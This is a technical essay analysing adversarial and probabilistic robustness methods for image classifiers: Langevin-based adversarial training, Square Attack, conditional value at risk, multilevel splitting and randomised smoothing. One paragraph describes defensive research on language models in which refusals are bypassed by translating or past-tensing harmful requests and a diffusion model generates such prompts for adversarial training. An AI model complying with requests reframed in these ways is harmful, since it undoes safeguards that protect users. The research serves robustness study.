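This density weights each perturbation by how far its loss exceeds a threshold c, just as Wang, Gao and Xie's quadratic charge does.

Robey and colleagues conclude from this that robust training doesn't require finding worst-case perturbations. That conclusion is too strong, because their proof assumes that some density attains the maximum. No density does so for the linear test loss, since only one corner has a loss of 1 and a density can't put all its mass on one point. The formula instead solves a smoothed version of the robust objective, in which the average square of the adversary's density is capped. As the cap rises, γ falls to zero, c approaches the maximum loss and the density concentrates on the worst perturbations. For the linear test loss,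 the cap must rise exponentially with m to keep the average loss at one half, as the calculation for the quadratic charge showed.

Since c and γ are unknown in practice, Robey and colleagues set c to zero and use a density proportional to the loss itself. They call it over-smoothed. Its average loss has a simple formula:

$$\mathbb{E}_\lambda L=\frac{\mathbb{E}_U L^2}{\mathbb{E}_U L}=\text{mean}+\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{mean}}.$$

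For the linear test loss plus 1, this equals 1 + 1/(3m), or 1.042 for m = 8 and 1.0004 for m = 784, while the maximum is 2. A perfect sampler for this density would train the network on nearly uniform noise.

Sampling from a density proportional to the loss helps when the loss varies a great deal. If the loss is 5 on a thousandth of the perturbation set and 0.01 elsewhere, the average loss is 0.015 under uniform draws and 1.67 under this density, which puts a third of its mass on the high-loss region. But image networks under noise don't seem to behave like this, especially robust ones. In Rice and colleagues' measurements on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network, the q-norm was 0.733 at q = 1 and 0.734 at q = 10. The loss hardly varied over most of the perturbation set, so perturbations drawn in proportion to it would have an average loss of about 0.73, while PGD found 1.411.

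### What the Langevin algorithm computes

The algorithm works very differently from a sampler for that density. Robey and colleagues derive its update from a Hamiltonian chain whose momentum has a Laplace distribution. The position then moves along the sign of the momentum, which gives

$$u\leftarrow\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(u+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla\log L+\sqrt{2\eta T}\,\xi\big)\Big),$$

where ξ is Laplace noise and T is a temperature. If T is zero, the logarithm drops out as well, because ∇log L equals ∇L divided by the positive number L and has the same signs. The update is then exactly PGD, and it would be the same for a density proportional to any positive power of the loss.

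In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the noise coefficient √(2ηT) was 0.0001. If the step size η was 2/255, as in the PGD baseline, sampling the density proportional to the loss (T = 1) would require a coefficient of about 0.125, roughly 1,250 times larger. In ordinary Langevin sampling, without taking the sign of the gradient, the coefficient used would correspond to a density proportional to the loss raised to a power of about 1.6 million. That target is close to the worst case and far from the over-smoothed density.

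The noise can reverse the direction of a step only for pixel values whose gradient is very small. Suppose that log L is linear and an adversary with a radius of 8/255 can raise it by 1. The average size of the gradient per pixel value is then about 0.01, or 100 times the noise coefficient, so nearly all signs stay the same.

Robey and colleagues tried coefficients from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁶ and found that robustness began to degrade above 10⁻⁴. If the sampling produced the gains, one would expect the opposite, because the largest coefficients come closest to sampling the stated density. They themselves write that each iteration "effectively amounts to a step of projected gradient ascent with noise".

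A little noise may still be useful at the start of the search. The algorithm as printed in Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, starts every search at u = 0. For CIFAR-10, the search loss was the relative entropy between the network's predictions with and without the perturbation. This loss is smallest at u = 0, where its gradient is zero, so the noise alone determines the first step. Starting from a random point would make this noise unnecessary.

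### Accuracy against PGD and TRADES

The method of Robey and colleagues also changes the training objective. It minimises the robust loss while requiring the loss on unperturbed examples (the ordinary loss) to stay below a limit ρ. A multiplier ν weights the ordinary loss, and during training it rises when that loss is above ρ and falls when it is below. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, combines a similar pair of losses with a fixed weight.

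The table shows their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Unperturbed accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.0% | 0.01% | 28 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 48.1% | 288 |
| TRADES | 80.7% | 49.6% | 422 |
| Langevin, ρ = 0.8 | 85.0% | 50.1% | 423 |
| Langevin, ρ = 1.1 | 82.1% | 51.7% | 421 |

Robey and colleagues point out that only their method passed both 85% unperturbed accuracy and 50% adversarial accuracy. Another table in the paper gives 83.8% instead of 85.0% for ρ = 0.8, but in that table the run with ρ = 0.7 passes both thresholds. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, accuracy under ten-step PGD differed little between methods, at 93.1% for PGD training, 94.0% for TRADES and 94.5% for the Langevin method.

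In a further experiment, the multiplier ν was held fixed instead of being adapted during training. With ν at 0.1, accuracy was 86.4% on unperturbed images and 49.5% under attack, and with ν at 0.2 it was 86.8% and 49.3%. The accuracy under attack is about the same as for TRADES, so the improvement over TRADES depends on adapting ν, as Robey and colleagues also conclude.

The higher accuracy on unperturbed images is harder to explain. The TRADES baseline weighted the relative-entropy loss six times as heavily as the ordinary loss, which is equivalent to ν = 1/6 up to an overall factor. The two methods should therefore behave almost identically at ν between 0.1 and 0.2, yet they differ by about six percentage points. The noise, the scale of the loss or details of the implementation could be responsible. Running the same code with a random start and no further noise would separate these explanations.

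The effect of the number of steps also suggests that the Langevin updates acted as optimisation. With ρ = 1.0, adversarial accuracy rose from 39.0% with one Langevin step to 50.2% with three and 51.2% with ten, then stayed nearly level. With PGD training it rose similarly, from 23.7% with one step to 41.5% with three and 48.1% with ten. A chain converging to a density proportional to the loss would have approached random noise, so longer runs would have produced weaker perturbations. The gap between the two methods partly reflects the different search loss, since the PGD runs used cross-entropy.

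I think these are the results of a good adversarial training method, but they are not evidence that sampling from the derived density works on images. The thesis describes them more cautiously than the 2021 paper did, saying the method performs similarly to the best baselines and in some cases better. The attack in these tests was also weaker than AutoAttack.

### Mixing time and the curse of dimensionality

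According to Robey's thesis, Hamiltonian methods "leverage the geometry of the distribution to overcome the curse of dimensionality". This is true for some losses, as the 500 Langevin steps on the linear test loss showed. Whether it holds in general depends on the mixing time, which is the number of steps a chain takes, from any starting point, before its distribution is close to the target.

Guarantees of fast mixing need assumptions about the target. According to *Some aspects of robustness in modern Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2025), conventional results require a strongly log-concave density, meaning that its logarithm curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount and so has a single peak. They also require the logarithm to have a Lipschitz-continuous gradient, which keeps the slope from changing abruptly. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, though according to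 the paper, experience suggests that conditions of this kind are the right ones.

A neural network's loss generally meets neither condition. It can have many peaks, and with ReLU activations its slope jumps. In their convergence argument, Robey and colleagues cite a result for log-concave densities and give the softmax output of a convolutional network as an example. The sampler requires log-concavity in the perturbation. A softmax output is log-concave in the last layer's scores, but those scores are not linear functions of the image, so the output need not be log-concave in the perturbation.

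A second peak is enough to make mixing exponentially slow. Let s be the mean of the coordinates of u, and take the loss

$$L(u)=\max\{s,\,-0.9\,s\}.$$

The highest peak is still 1, at the corner where every coordinate is 1, and the opposite corner has a lower peak of 0.9. A chain that moves in small steps has to pass through s = 0, where the loss is zero, to get from one side to the other. At the temperature 0.232/m, the Gibbs distribution makes this region less likely than the lower peak by a factor of about e^(1.83m). For m = 784, a chain that starts on the side with the lower peak would take roughly 10^622 steps to leave it, more than the number of draws that uniform sampling needs.

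Training, however, doesn't require a chain that mixes. In this example, half of all random starting points lie on the higher-loss side, so a few restarts will almost certainly find it. Even a chain stuck on the lower-loss side averages a loss of about 0.67, compared with 0.77 on the other. Short runs of gradient ascent with random restarts would work just as well, and they aren't designed to sample from a distribution.

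### Random search that keeps its improvements

A search can also do much better than independent draws without using gradients. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) attacks image classifiers using only the scores for each class. The algorithm changes the current perturbation at random and keeps the change only if it makes the attack more effective.

For the maximum norm, the attack begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide that change every pixel value by +ε or −ε. For each proposal, it then picks a square at a random position and sets the change in each colour channel within it to +ε or −ε. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule with a default budget of 10,000 queries. The attack stops as soon as the network misclassifies the image.

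In untargeted attacks, where any wrong label counts as success, Square Attack used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier attack of this kind on several ImageNet networks under the maximum norm. Andriushchenko and colleagues also report that it sometimes succeeded more often than attacks with full access to the network's gradients, since those gradients can be misleading.

The linear test loss shows why guidance reduces the number of draws needed. With m = 784, uniform sampling needs at least 10^139 draws on average to reach half the maximum. Successful perturbations tend to lie at corners of the cube, but by the same Chernoff argument, sampling only random corners takes at least 10^44 draws. This is still infeasible because a single draw has to get about three quarters of the coordinates right by chance.

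Now start at one random corner, flip one randomly chosen coordinate at a time, and keep only the flips that raise the loss. After n proposals, the loss is about

$$1-e^{-n/m},$$

which reaches one half at n = 0.69m. That takes about 540 proposals for MNIST, 2,100 for CIFAR-10 and 104,000 for an ImageNet photograph. The exponential growth has disappeared because the search keeps each correct coordinate and no longer has to find them all at once.

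Squares reduce the number of proposals further when neighbouring pixels should change in the same direction. If the best signs were constant within blocks of 16 by 16 pixels in each colour, an ImageNet photograph would have 588 blocks, and a search that flipped whole blocks would need only about 400 proposals. Andriushchenko and colleagues similarly justify the squares by noting that image networks process local patches with convolutional filters.

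This doesn't contradict the exponential lower bound of Malherbe and Vayatis. Their proof uses a spike on a flat surface, where no proposal partly improves the loss. The corner search fails in the same way when the loss is the smallest coordinate. This loss is −1 at every corner except the one where all coordinates are 1, so a flip hardly ever raises it, and the search has 2^m corners to try. Gradient ascent solves this problem easily because it can move inside the cube and raise the lowest coordinate.

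Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove a convergence result for random search on smooth functions, with no limit on the perturbation. The smallest expected gradient length in T steps falls as 1/√T, provided that the proposals have a large enough component in every direction. For proposals in uniformly random directions in m dimensions, the constant in this bound grows as √m, so the required number of steps grows in proportion to m. The result guarantees only a critical point, and the condition on the proposals does not directly hold for the squares.

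Such a search is still slow for training because it must run its many proposals one after another. It makes more sense for testing the finished model, or for perturbations such as cropping that have no useful gradient.

### Learning where to sample

Another way to improve on uniform draws is to train a generative model to propose inputs. *From Snow to Rain* does this for traffic signs with a weather model, and *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) does it for language models. A language model that has learned to refuse a harmful request may still comply when the user translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues attribute this to training sets that contain too few kinds of prompts.

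Their sampler is a diffusion language model that learns the joint distribution of prompts and answers, so it can start from a harmful answer and fill in prompts that would plausibly lead to it. They generated 1,000 prompts for each type of harmful behaviour and kept the 16 that worked best against the model in training, 1,600 in total. The generated prompts were more varied than those from two other attacks and transferred better to other models.

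Hu and colleagues use the diffusion model to improve the M training examples. They still use gradient ascent for the inner maximum, searching for the worst perturbation of each prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its words inside the model. They report considerably better robustness than earlier methods that train on fixed datasets.

They also prove that if the generator's prompts differ from the true distribution by at most a in total variation, averaged over harmful answers, the robust loss on generated prompts is within 2Ba of the true one, where B bounds the loss. This bound does not depend on the dimension because the theorem assumes an accurate generator, and it does not address how hard such a generator is to train. The bound applies to the generator's full output, but the training set contained only the most effective prompts, which have a different distribution.

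## Guarantees about most perturbations instead of all

A user who needs correct behaviour on most perturbations rather than all can go back to independent draws, and a few hundred per example are enough in any dimension. On image-sized inputs, however, the small fraction of perturbations outside this guarantee includes nearly all those an adversary would use.

### Average, quantile and worst fraction

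Let L be the loss at a random perturbation of one example, and let q be the fraction of perturbations that the user is willing to neglect. Three targets are weaker than the true maximum:

- the average loss over all perturbations;
- the quantile, which is the smallest number that at most a fraction q of the perturbations exceed;
- the conditional value at risk, which is the average loss over the worst fraction q.

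Suppose that q is 0.01 and the loss is 1 on 0.5% of the perturbations and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.005, the quantile is 0 and the conditional value at risk is 0.5. If the loss in the bad region rises to 1,000, the quantile is still 0, but the conditional value at risk rises to 500. The quantile is unaffected by the size of the losses in a bad region smaller than q.

The name "conditional value at risk" comes from finance, where the quantile is called value at risk. It has a convenient formula:

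$$C_q=\min_{\alpha}\Big\{\alpha+\frac1q\,\mathbb{E}\max(L-\alpha,0)\Big\}.$$

The slope of the bracketed expression in α is 1 − Pr(L > α)/q, which is zero when a fraction q of the losses lie above α. The minimizing α is therefore the quantile, and the expression then equals the average of the losses above it. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, so is C_q, but the quantile may not be. C_q is never below the quantile, so lowering C_q lowers an upper bound on the quantile.

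C_q is also the most that an adversary can achieve by choosing a distribution of perturbations whose density relative to uniform sampling never exceeds 1/q. The best such distribution is uniform over the worst fraction q of perturbations, and its relative entropy is log(1/q). For q = 0.01 this is 4.6 nats regardless of dimension, so Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives about 100 draws. By comparison, the Gibbs distribution at half the maximum had a relative entropy of 906 nats for the linear test loss with m = 784.

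### Why 688 draws are enough

Control engineers reached a similar guarantee in the 1990s. They wanted to know whether a controller would still work when physical quantities such as mass or friction differed from their assumed values, but checking every combination was often infeasible. Roberto Tempo, Er-Wei Bai and Fabrizio Dabbene proposed testing the controller on N random combinations and recording the worst result.

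As with the largest-of-N estimate, all N draws miss the worst fraction q with probability at most (1 − q)^N. With probability at least 1 − δ, at most a fraction q of the perturbations therefore exceed the largest sampled loss if

$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-q)\big)}.$$

For q = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 687.3, so 688 draws are enough for any loss in any dimension. Estimating a failure fraction to within q = 0.01 with the same confidence would take about 38,000 draws by Hoeffding's inequality. The Hoeffding bound grows as 1/q², while the bound here grows only as 1/q because it requires just one draw from the worst fraction q of perturbations.

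The confidence applies to each example separately. With 688 draws for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the guarantee could fail for around 50 of them. Making it hold for all the images at once with 99.9% probability takes 1,764 draws per image.

Like Hoeffding's inequality, the guarantee holds only for a model that the user fixed before drawing. In control theory, the scenario approach extends it to models fitted to the draws, provided the loss is convex. The user draws N perturbations and then finds the parameters θ and the smallest bound t such that the loss is at most t on every draw. The loss could be the total loss of a linear classifier when the same disturbance hits all training examples. In 2008, Marco Campi and Simone Garatti proved that the chance of more than a fraction q of all perturbations exceeding t is at most

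$$\sum_{i=0}^{p}\binom{N}{i}q^i(1-q)^{N-i}.$$

With no parameters to choose (p = 0), the bound reduces to its first term, which is again (1 − q)^N. With p parameters, N has to be somewhat larger than p/q. A linear classifier on CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 weights and an offset, so for the same q and δ it needs about 325,000 draws instead of 688. N therefore grows with the dimension through p, but linearly instead of exponentially. The theorem does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex in their parameters.

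### What the last percent contains

The guarantee does not bound the losses on the neglected fraction of perturbations. The table compares the three targets for the linear test loss at q = 0.01.

| m | Average | 99th percentile | Average of the worst 1% | True maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 784 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.055 | 1 |
| 3,072 | 0 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 1 |
| 150,528 | 0 | 0.0035 | 0.0040 | 1 |

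With eight input dimensions, 99% of perturbations produce losses of at most about half the maximum. For a CIFAR-10 image, 99% produce losses of at most 2.4% of the maximum. A guarantee that 99% of perturbations are safe is therefore much weaker for the image.

The same effect explains a theorem that *Probabilistically Robust Learning* presents as an advantage of high dimension. The theorem concerns two classes of normally distributed data, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball of radius ε. The best linear classifier for the quantile target has almost the same error as the best classifier without perturbations. The gap shrinks as 1/√m for any fixed q above zero, but it does not shrink against a true adversary.

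In the proof, neglecting a fraction q replaces the radius ε with a smaller one, which is about

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\Phi^{-1}(1-q)}{\sqrt m},$$

where Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33 is the 99th percentile of the standard normal distribution. For q = 0.01, this is 4.2% of ε with 3,072 inputs and 0.6% with 150,528. The classifier gives up almost no accuracy because it protects against an adversary with only a few percent of the stated budget, or less. To protect against half the budget with 3,072 inputs, q would have to be about 10^(−192) or smaller.

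*Probabilistically Robust Learning* also claims that its approach can need fewer training examples M. For any threshold q₀ below one half, the paper constructs a family of classifiers that needs on the order of log(1/q₀) examples for worst-case robustness, but only a constant number when the user neglects a fraction of perturbations between q₀ and 1 − q₀. This proves only that such families exist, and image networks may not be among them.

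### Training on one noisy copy

For the average loss, training can be as cheap as ordinary training. In *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*, Wang and colleagues minimise what they call the statistically robust risk, the average over training examples of the average loss under random perturbations:

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{E}_{u}\,L(\theta,z_i+u).$$

One perturbation per example is often enough to estimate such an average, in evaluation as well as training. If a network classifies 92.4% of noisy test images correctly, a test with 10,000 images and one draw per image has a standard error of 0.27 percentage points. More draws per image reduce only the part of this error that comes from the noise, not the part that comes from the choice of images. Estimating quantiles takes more draws per image, because one draw is not enough to tell whether an image fails on 0.1% or 5%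 of perturbations.

Wang and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 in four ways, with five runs each. Their smaller noise radius corresponds to 8/255 in pixel values, and the larger one to about 25/255. The table gives test accuracy.

| Training | Unperturbed | Noise, 8/255 | Noise, 25/255 | 7-step PGD attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9% | 89.4% | 57.6% | 0.0% |
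| Noise, 8/255 | 92.2% | 92.4% | 76.0% | 0.2% |
| Noise, 25/255 | 87.9% | 88.1% | 89.9% | 3.0% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 88.1% | 88.1% | 86.1% | 40.1% |

Noise training did best under the noise it was designed for, beating PGD training by about four points, and PGD training took about six times as long. But noise training gave almost no protection against the PGD attack. PGD training also held up far better than noise training of the same radius when the noise grew to 25/255, so it may be safer when the noise strength is unknown. Training on the stronger noise closes that gap but lowers accuracy on unperturbed images by about five points.

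The gap between training and test accuracy was also smaller for noise. It was 27 points for the PGD-trained network under attack, but at most about 8 points for any network on unperturbed or noisy images. Wang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. Their bound on this gap for noise grows only with the logarithm of the widest layer's width, while the corresponding measure of complexity for worst-case loss is at least of order √m. They concede that the worst-case result doesn't directly bound the adversarial gap.

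In a separate test on MNIST, they weighted the digit 8 by 100 in the loss, as a simple model of a class that a system must not miss. The ordinarily trained network soon overfitted, and its weighted loss under Gaussian noise was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the noise-trained network. The noise-trained network had a lower loss on noisy test images than the ordinary network had on clean ones.

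### Training on the worst fraction

*Probabilistically Robust Learning* aims between the average and the maximum by minimising C_q. For each batch, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw N uniform perturbations of each example and compute their losses.
2. Raise the example's threshold α if more than a fraction q of these losses exceed it, and lower it otherwise.
3. Repeat both steps several times.
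4. Update the network using only the losses above α.

The experiments used N = 20, the largest value tried. The main measure was quantile accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under at least a fraction 1 − q of perturbations. The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255.

| Training | Unperturbed | Random perturbations | PGD attack | Quantile accuracy, q = 0.01 |
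|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.4% | 91.3% | 1.3% | 79.2% |
| Random noise | 94.2% | 91.2% | 1.1% | 79.2% |
| Soft maximum | 93.2% | 90.0% | 8.9% | 76.5% |
| q-norm, Hamiltonian sampling | 85.1% | 84.4% | 3.2% | 74.8% |
| PGD | 84.4% | 84.2% | 47.1% | 82.3% |
| Conditional value at risk | 93.8% | 93.8% | 0.7% | 88.6% |

On the measure it was designed for, the method scored six points higher than PGD training, and it was over nine points more accurate on unperturbed images. Under attack, it was no better than ordinary training. This agrees with the calculation for the test loss, since a PGD attack relies mostly on the worst one percent of perturbations. On MNIST, the method's accuracy under attack was 26.0%, compared with 94.5% for PGD training.

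It is less clear that the worst fraction produced these gains. With 20 draws, there is an 82% chance that none lands in the worst 1%. If the algorithm found the best α for its 20 losses, every q up to 0.05 would give the same result, which is the largest of those losses.

According to the appendix, q was chosen by cross-validation from values between 0.01 and 4. Puzzlingly, larger values tended to give higher quantile accuracy. The researchers suggest that training may be unstable when q is small. One cause could be the step size of 1 for α. If all 20 losses lie above α and q is 0.01, a single step raises α by 99. Each later step lowers it by only 1, so even after 20 steps no ordinary loss exceeds α and the network learns nothing from that example.

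At the other end of the range, q is above 1 and so cannot be a proportion. The formula for C_q then has no minimum, because its value falls without limit as α decreases. Once α is below all the losses, step 4 uses all of them, and the update becomes ordinary noise training with 20 draws, apart from a constant factor. If cross-validation picked such a value, the algorithm was in effect minimising the average loss.

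The noise-training baseline scored no better than ordinary training, which seems to count against this explanation. However, that result is surprising, because noise training at the same radius raised accuracy under noise by three points in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

### Does PGD training do as well?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison in *PRBench*, training 229 models on seven image datasets and measuring both adversarial and probabilistic robustness. They conclude that PGD training and its variants usually achieve better probabilistic robustness than the methods designed for it. They cautiously suggest that there may be little practical need for these specialised methods.

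This conclusion depends on which images are counted. Zhang and colleagues measure probabilistic robustness only on test images that the network classifies correctly without noise, so a network's errors on unperturbed images do not lower its score. The table covers a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. The fourth column is their measure, and the fifth multiplies it by the accuracy on unperturbed images, which gives the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly both without noise and on at least 99% of perturbations.

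| Training | Unperturbed | AutoAttack | Robust to 99%, among correct images | Robust to 99%, among all images | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85.2% | 3 |
| Uniform noise, one draw | 94.2% | 0.0% | 94.9% | 89.4% | 3 |
| Conditional value at risk, 20 draws | 89.9% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83.2% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 98.0% | 82.2% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 98.1% | 85.9% | 27 |
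| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 98.2% | 84.8% | 160 |

KL-PGD searches for the perturbation that changes the network's predictions most and then trains on it with the usual loss. AT-PR runs several PGD searches and trains on the adversarial example with the largest region of errors around it.

PGD training leads noise training by three points among correctly classified images, but trails it by seven among all images, where it falls below even ordinary training. The same reversal appears in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, where dividing the quantile accuracies by the unperturbed accuracies puts PGD training ahead, 97.6% to 94.4%.

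Zhang and colleagues call the earlier code's inclusion of misclassified images a potential inconsistency and leave those images out. They quote another paper's view that a misclassified image should have zero robustness, but that view supports counting such images as failures, which keeps them in the denominator. A rate computed over all images is more useful to someone who wants to know how often the system will be right under noise.

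Stronger noise favours PGD training somewhat more. At a radius of 0.12, about four times the training radius, the PGD-trained network correctly classified 79.5% of noisy images, counting images it misclassified without noise as failures. The network trained on uniform noise scored 66.4%, but one trained on Gaussian noise scored 79.6%. Noise training compared better with PGD training on large pretrained transformers. With ViT-L, a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, training on uniform noise gave 89.1% at this radius and PGD training gave 85.6%.

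In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, training on the conditional value at risk took twice as long as PGD training, although *Probabilistically Robust Learning* claims that it needs considerably less computation. It also did worse than noise training with one draw on both measures of probabilistic robustness. The resulting network withstood a 20-step PGD attack on 33% of images but AutoAttack on none, which suggests that the PGD attack failed on those images because the network's gradients were misleading.

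Both quantile measures use 100 draws per test image, which is few for a threshold of 1%. An image passes if at most one draw causes an error, so an image with a true failure rate of 2% still passes about 40% of the time. Requiring 688 draws without any error would give 99.9% confidence that an image's failure rate is below 1%, but it would take about seven times as much computation.

### Failure rates too small to sample

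A 1% failure rate is high for many uses. A camera that records 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, so if each image fails independently with probability 1%, the system makes about 1,080 errors an hour. At a failure rate of one in a million, it makes about one error every nine hours, but confirming such a rate by plain sampling takes millions of draws per image.

Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, solved this with multilevel splitting, a method from the 1950s for estimating the probability of rare events. Let s(u) be the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the right class, so that the network fails when s(u) ≥ 0. The method places rising levels ℓ₁ < ℓ₂ < … < ℓ_K = 0 on the way to failure and writes the failure probability as a product:

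$$\Pr(s\ge 0)=\Pr(s\ge \ell_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K}\Pr(s\ge \ell_k\mid s\ge \ell_{k-1}).$$

Each factor can be a moderate number such as 0.1, which a modest sample can estimate. Webb and colleagues use an adaptive version that finds the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N random perturbations and compute s for each.
2. Set the next level so that a chosen fraction, say a tenth, of the perturbations lie above it.
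3. Discard the rest and refill the sample with copies of the survivors.
4. Move each copy at random several times, rejecting any move that falls below the level, so that the copies spread out.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, and multiply the fractions.

A failure rate of 10⁻¹² then takes about 12 levels. With 10,000 perturbations and ten moves per level, the estimate takes about 1.1 million forward passes. In the ideal case, where the moves make the copies independent, the relative error is around 10%. Plain sampling would need 10¹⁴ draws for the same accuracy.

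The number of levels in splitting grows with the logarithm of the failure rate, which removes the exponential growth for the linear test loss. With m = 784, about one perturbation in 10^141 reaches half the maximum, so splitting needs roughly 141 levels. Like the random search that keeps its improvements, splitting depends on partial progress, so it can miss a narrow spike or settle on the wrong peak.

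For a network with no failures, the levels would approach zero without reaching it. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running product falls below a chosen threshold and report a failure rate of zero. Since the product can only fall, the final estimate would also be below the threshold. The reported zero is only statistical evidence, which they accept because exact verification did not scale to common image classifiers.

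### Sensor noise and adversaries

Whether a small failure rate is good enough depends on where the perturbations come from. Wang and colleagues give the example of medical images with different noise from different hospitals' scanners. Worst-case training might make a network fully robust on 80% of patients while random noise often fools it on the other 20%. A network that is right under 95% of random perturbations overall would misdiagnose fewer people, even if an adversary could fool it on many more images. Webb and colleagues add that a maker of self-driving cars cannot expect a perfectly robust network and needs to know how often its network will fail.

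This argument requires the sampled perturbations to resemble the real ones. Independent noise on every pixel is a fair model of an imperfect sensor, but fog, blur or a tilted camera changes many pixels together. A user can sample from a model of those changes instead, and the 688-draw guarantee applies to any distribution. It doesn't cover perturbations that are too rare under the chosen distribution, but that distribution need not be exact. In Wang and colleagues' MNIST tests, a network trained on heavy-tailed Cauchy noise also did reasonably well under uniform noise.

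An adversary with access to the network's gradients can search directly for the perturbations that the guarantee excludes, instead of sampling from the distribution used in the guarantee. Making the excluded fraction smaller hardly slows this search. On the linear test loss with m = 784, a model could be safe on all but one perturbation in 10^100, and a single gradient step would still find the worst one.

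## Random noise that yields a worst-case certificate

If a guarantee covers only most perturbations, an adversary can still search for one it doesn't cover. Randomised smoothing addresses this by changing the classifier. To label an image, the user adds Gaussian noise to many copies of it, labels each copy with an ordinary network and returns the most frequent label. A theorem then converts that label's share of the votes into a radius within which no perturbation can change the result.

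### From a vote share to a radius

Let F be the ordinary network, known as the base classifier, and let v be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the m coordinates. The smoothed classifier is

$$F_\sigma(z)=\arg\max_{c}\ \Pr\big(F(z+v)=c\big).$$

Suppose that under this noise the base classifier returns the top class with probability P_A and every other class with probability at most P_B. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove that the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every perturbation u with a Euclidean length below

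$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(P_A)-\Phi^{-1}(P_B)\Big),$$

where Φ⁻¹ again gives the percentiles of the standard normal distribution. Since P_B is at most 1 − P_A, the simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(P_A) is always safe. Earlier papers had proved smaller radii for the same setting.

The proof looks for the worst base classifier that could have produced the observed vote. Take two classes, A and B. The region that F labels B has probability 1 − P_A under noise around z. Moving the image by u moves the noise with it, and the adversary wants the B region to gain as much probability as possible. The worst region of a given initial probability consists of the points where the density rises by the largest factor. At the point z + v, this factor is

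$$\exp\!\left(\frac{u\cdot v}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|u\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends on v only through its component along u. The worst B region is therefore everything beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to u. (Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the general form of this argument in 1933, for statistical tests.) Only one dimension now matters, and after the move the probability of A is at least

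$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(P_A)-\frac{\|u\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

If P_A is 0.9, a perturbation of length σ can lower it to 0.61 at worst, and lowering it to one half takes a length of at least 1.28σ.

No proof can give a larger radius from these probabilities alone, because the base classifier might have the flat boundary. For a linear classifier with two classes, smoothing does not change the predictions, and the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Cohen and colleagues construct a one-dimensional example in which the smoothed classifier gives the same label everywhere, yet the certified radius is close to zero.

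The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, not the base network. The earlier distance of 2.33σ for a network that errs on 1% of noisy copies assumed a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, that distance is a guaranteed minimum whatever the shape of the boundary.

### The number of draws

Nobody can compute P_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on its probability that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains. The second set has to be fresh because the class that wins in one sample tends to appear more often there than its true probability implies.

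For a fixed model, the estimate of P_A is an average of values that are each 0 or 1, so its sampling error does not depend on m. The largest-of-N estimate needed exponentially many draws on the linear test loss because at least one had to land near the worst perturbation. Smoothing needs no such draw, because the sample only estimates an average over noise added to the unperturbed image, and the theorem turns that average into a worst-case guarantee.

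The size of the certified radius does depend on N. If all N draws agree, the argument that gave 688 draws for a 1% failure rate shows with 99.9% confidence that P_A is at least 0.001^(1/N). The radius is then at least

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/N}\big).$$

| Draws, all in agreement | Lower bound on P_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 3.81σ |
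| 218,000 | 0.99997 | 4.00σ |
| 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 1 − 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.62σ |

These figures are the same for an input of eight measurements and for a photograph with 150,528 values. The radius grows only about as fast as the square root of log N. Doubling the 3.81σ radius possible with 100,000 draws would take 5.6 × 10¹⁴ draws, or about 19,000 years per ImageNet photograph at the speed Cohen and colleagues report. The practical way to certify a larger radius is to raise σ, which makes the images harder to recognise.

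When the vote is less one-sided, a small sample gives most of the available radius. If 900 of 1,000 draws agree, the certified radius is about 1.11σ. If 90,000 of 100,000 agree, it is 1.26σ, and if the true probability is 0.9, more draws would not raise it above 1.28σ.

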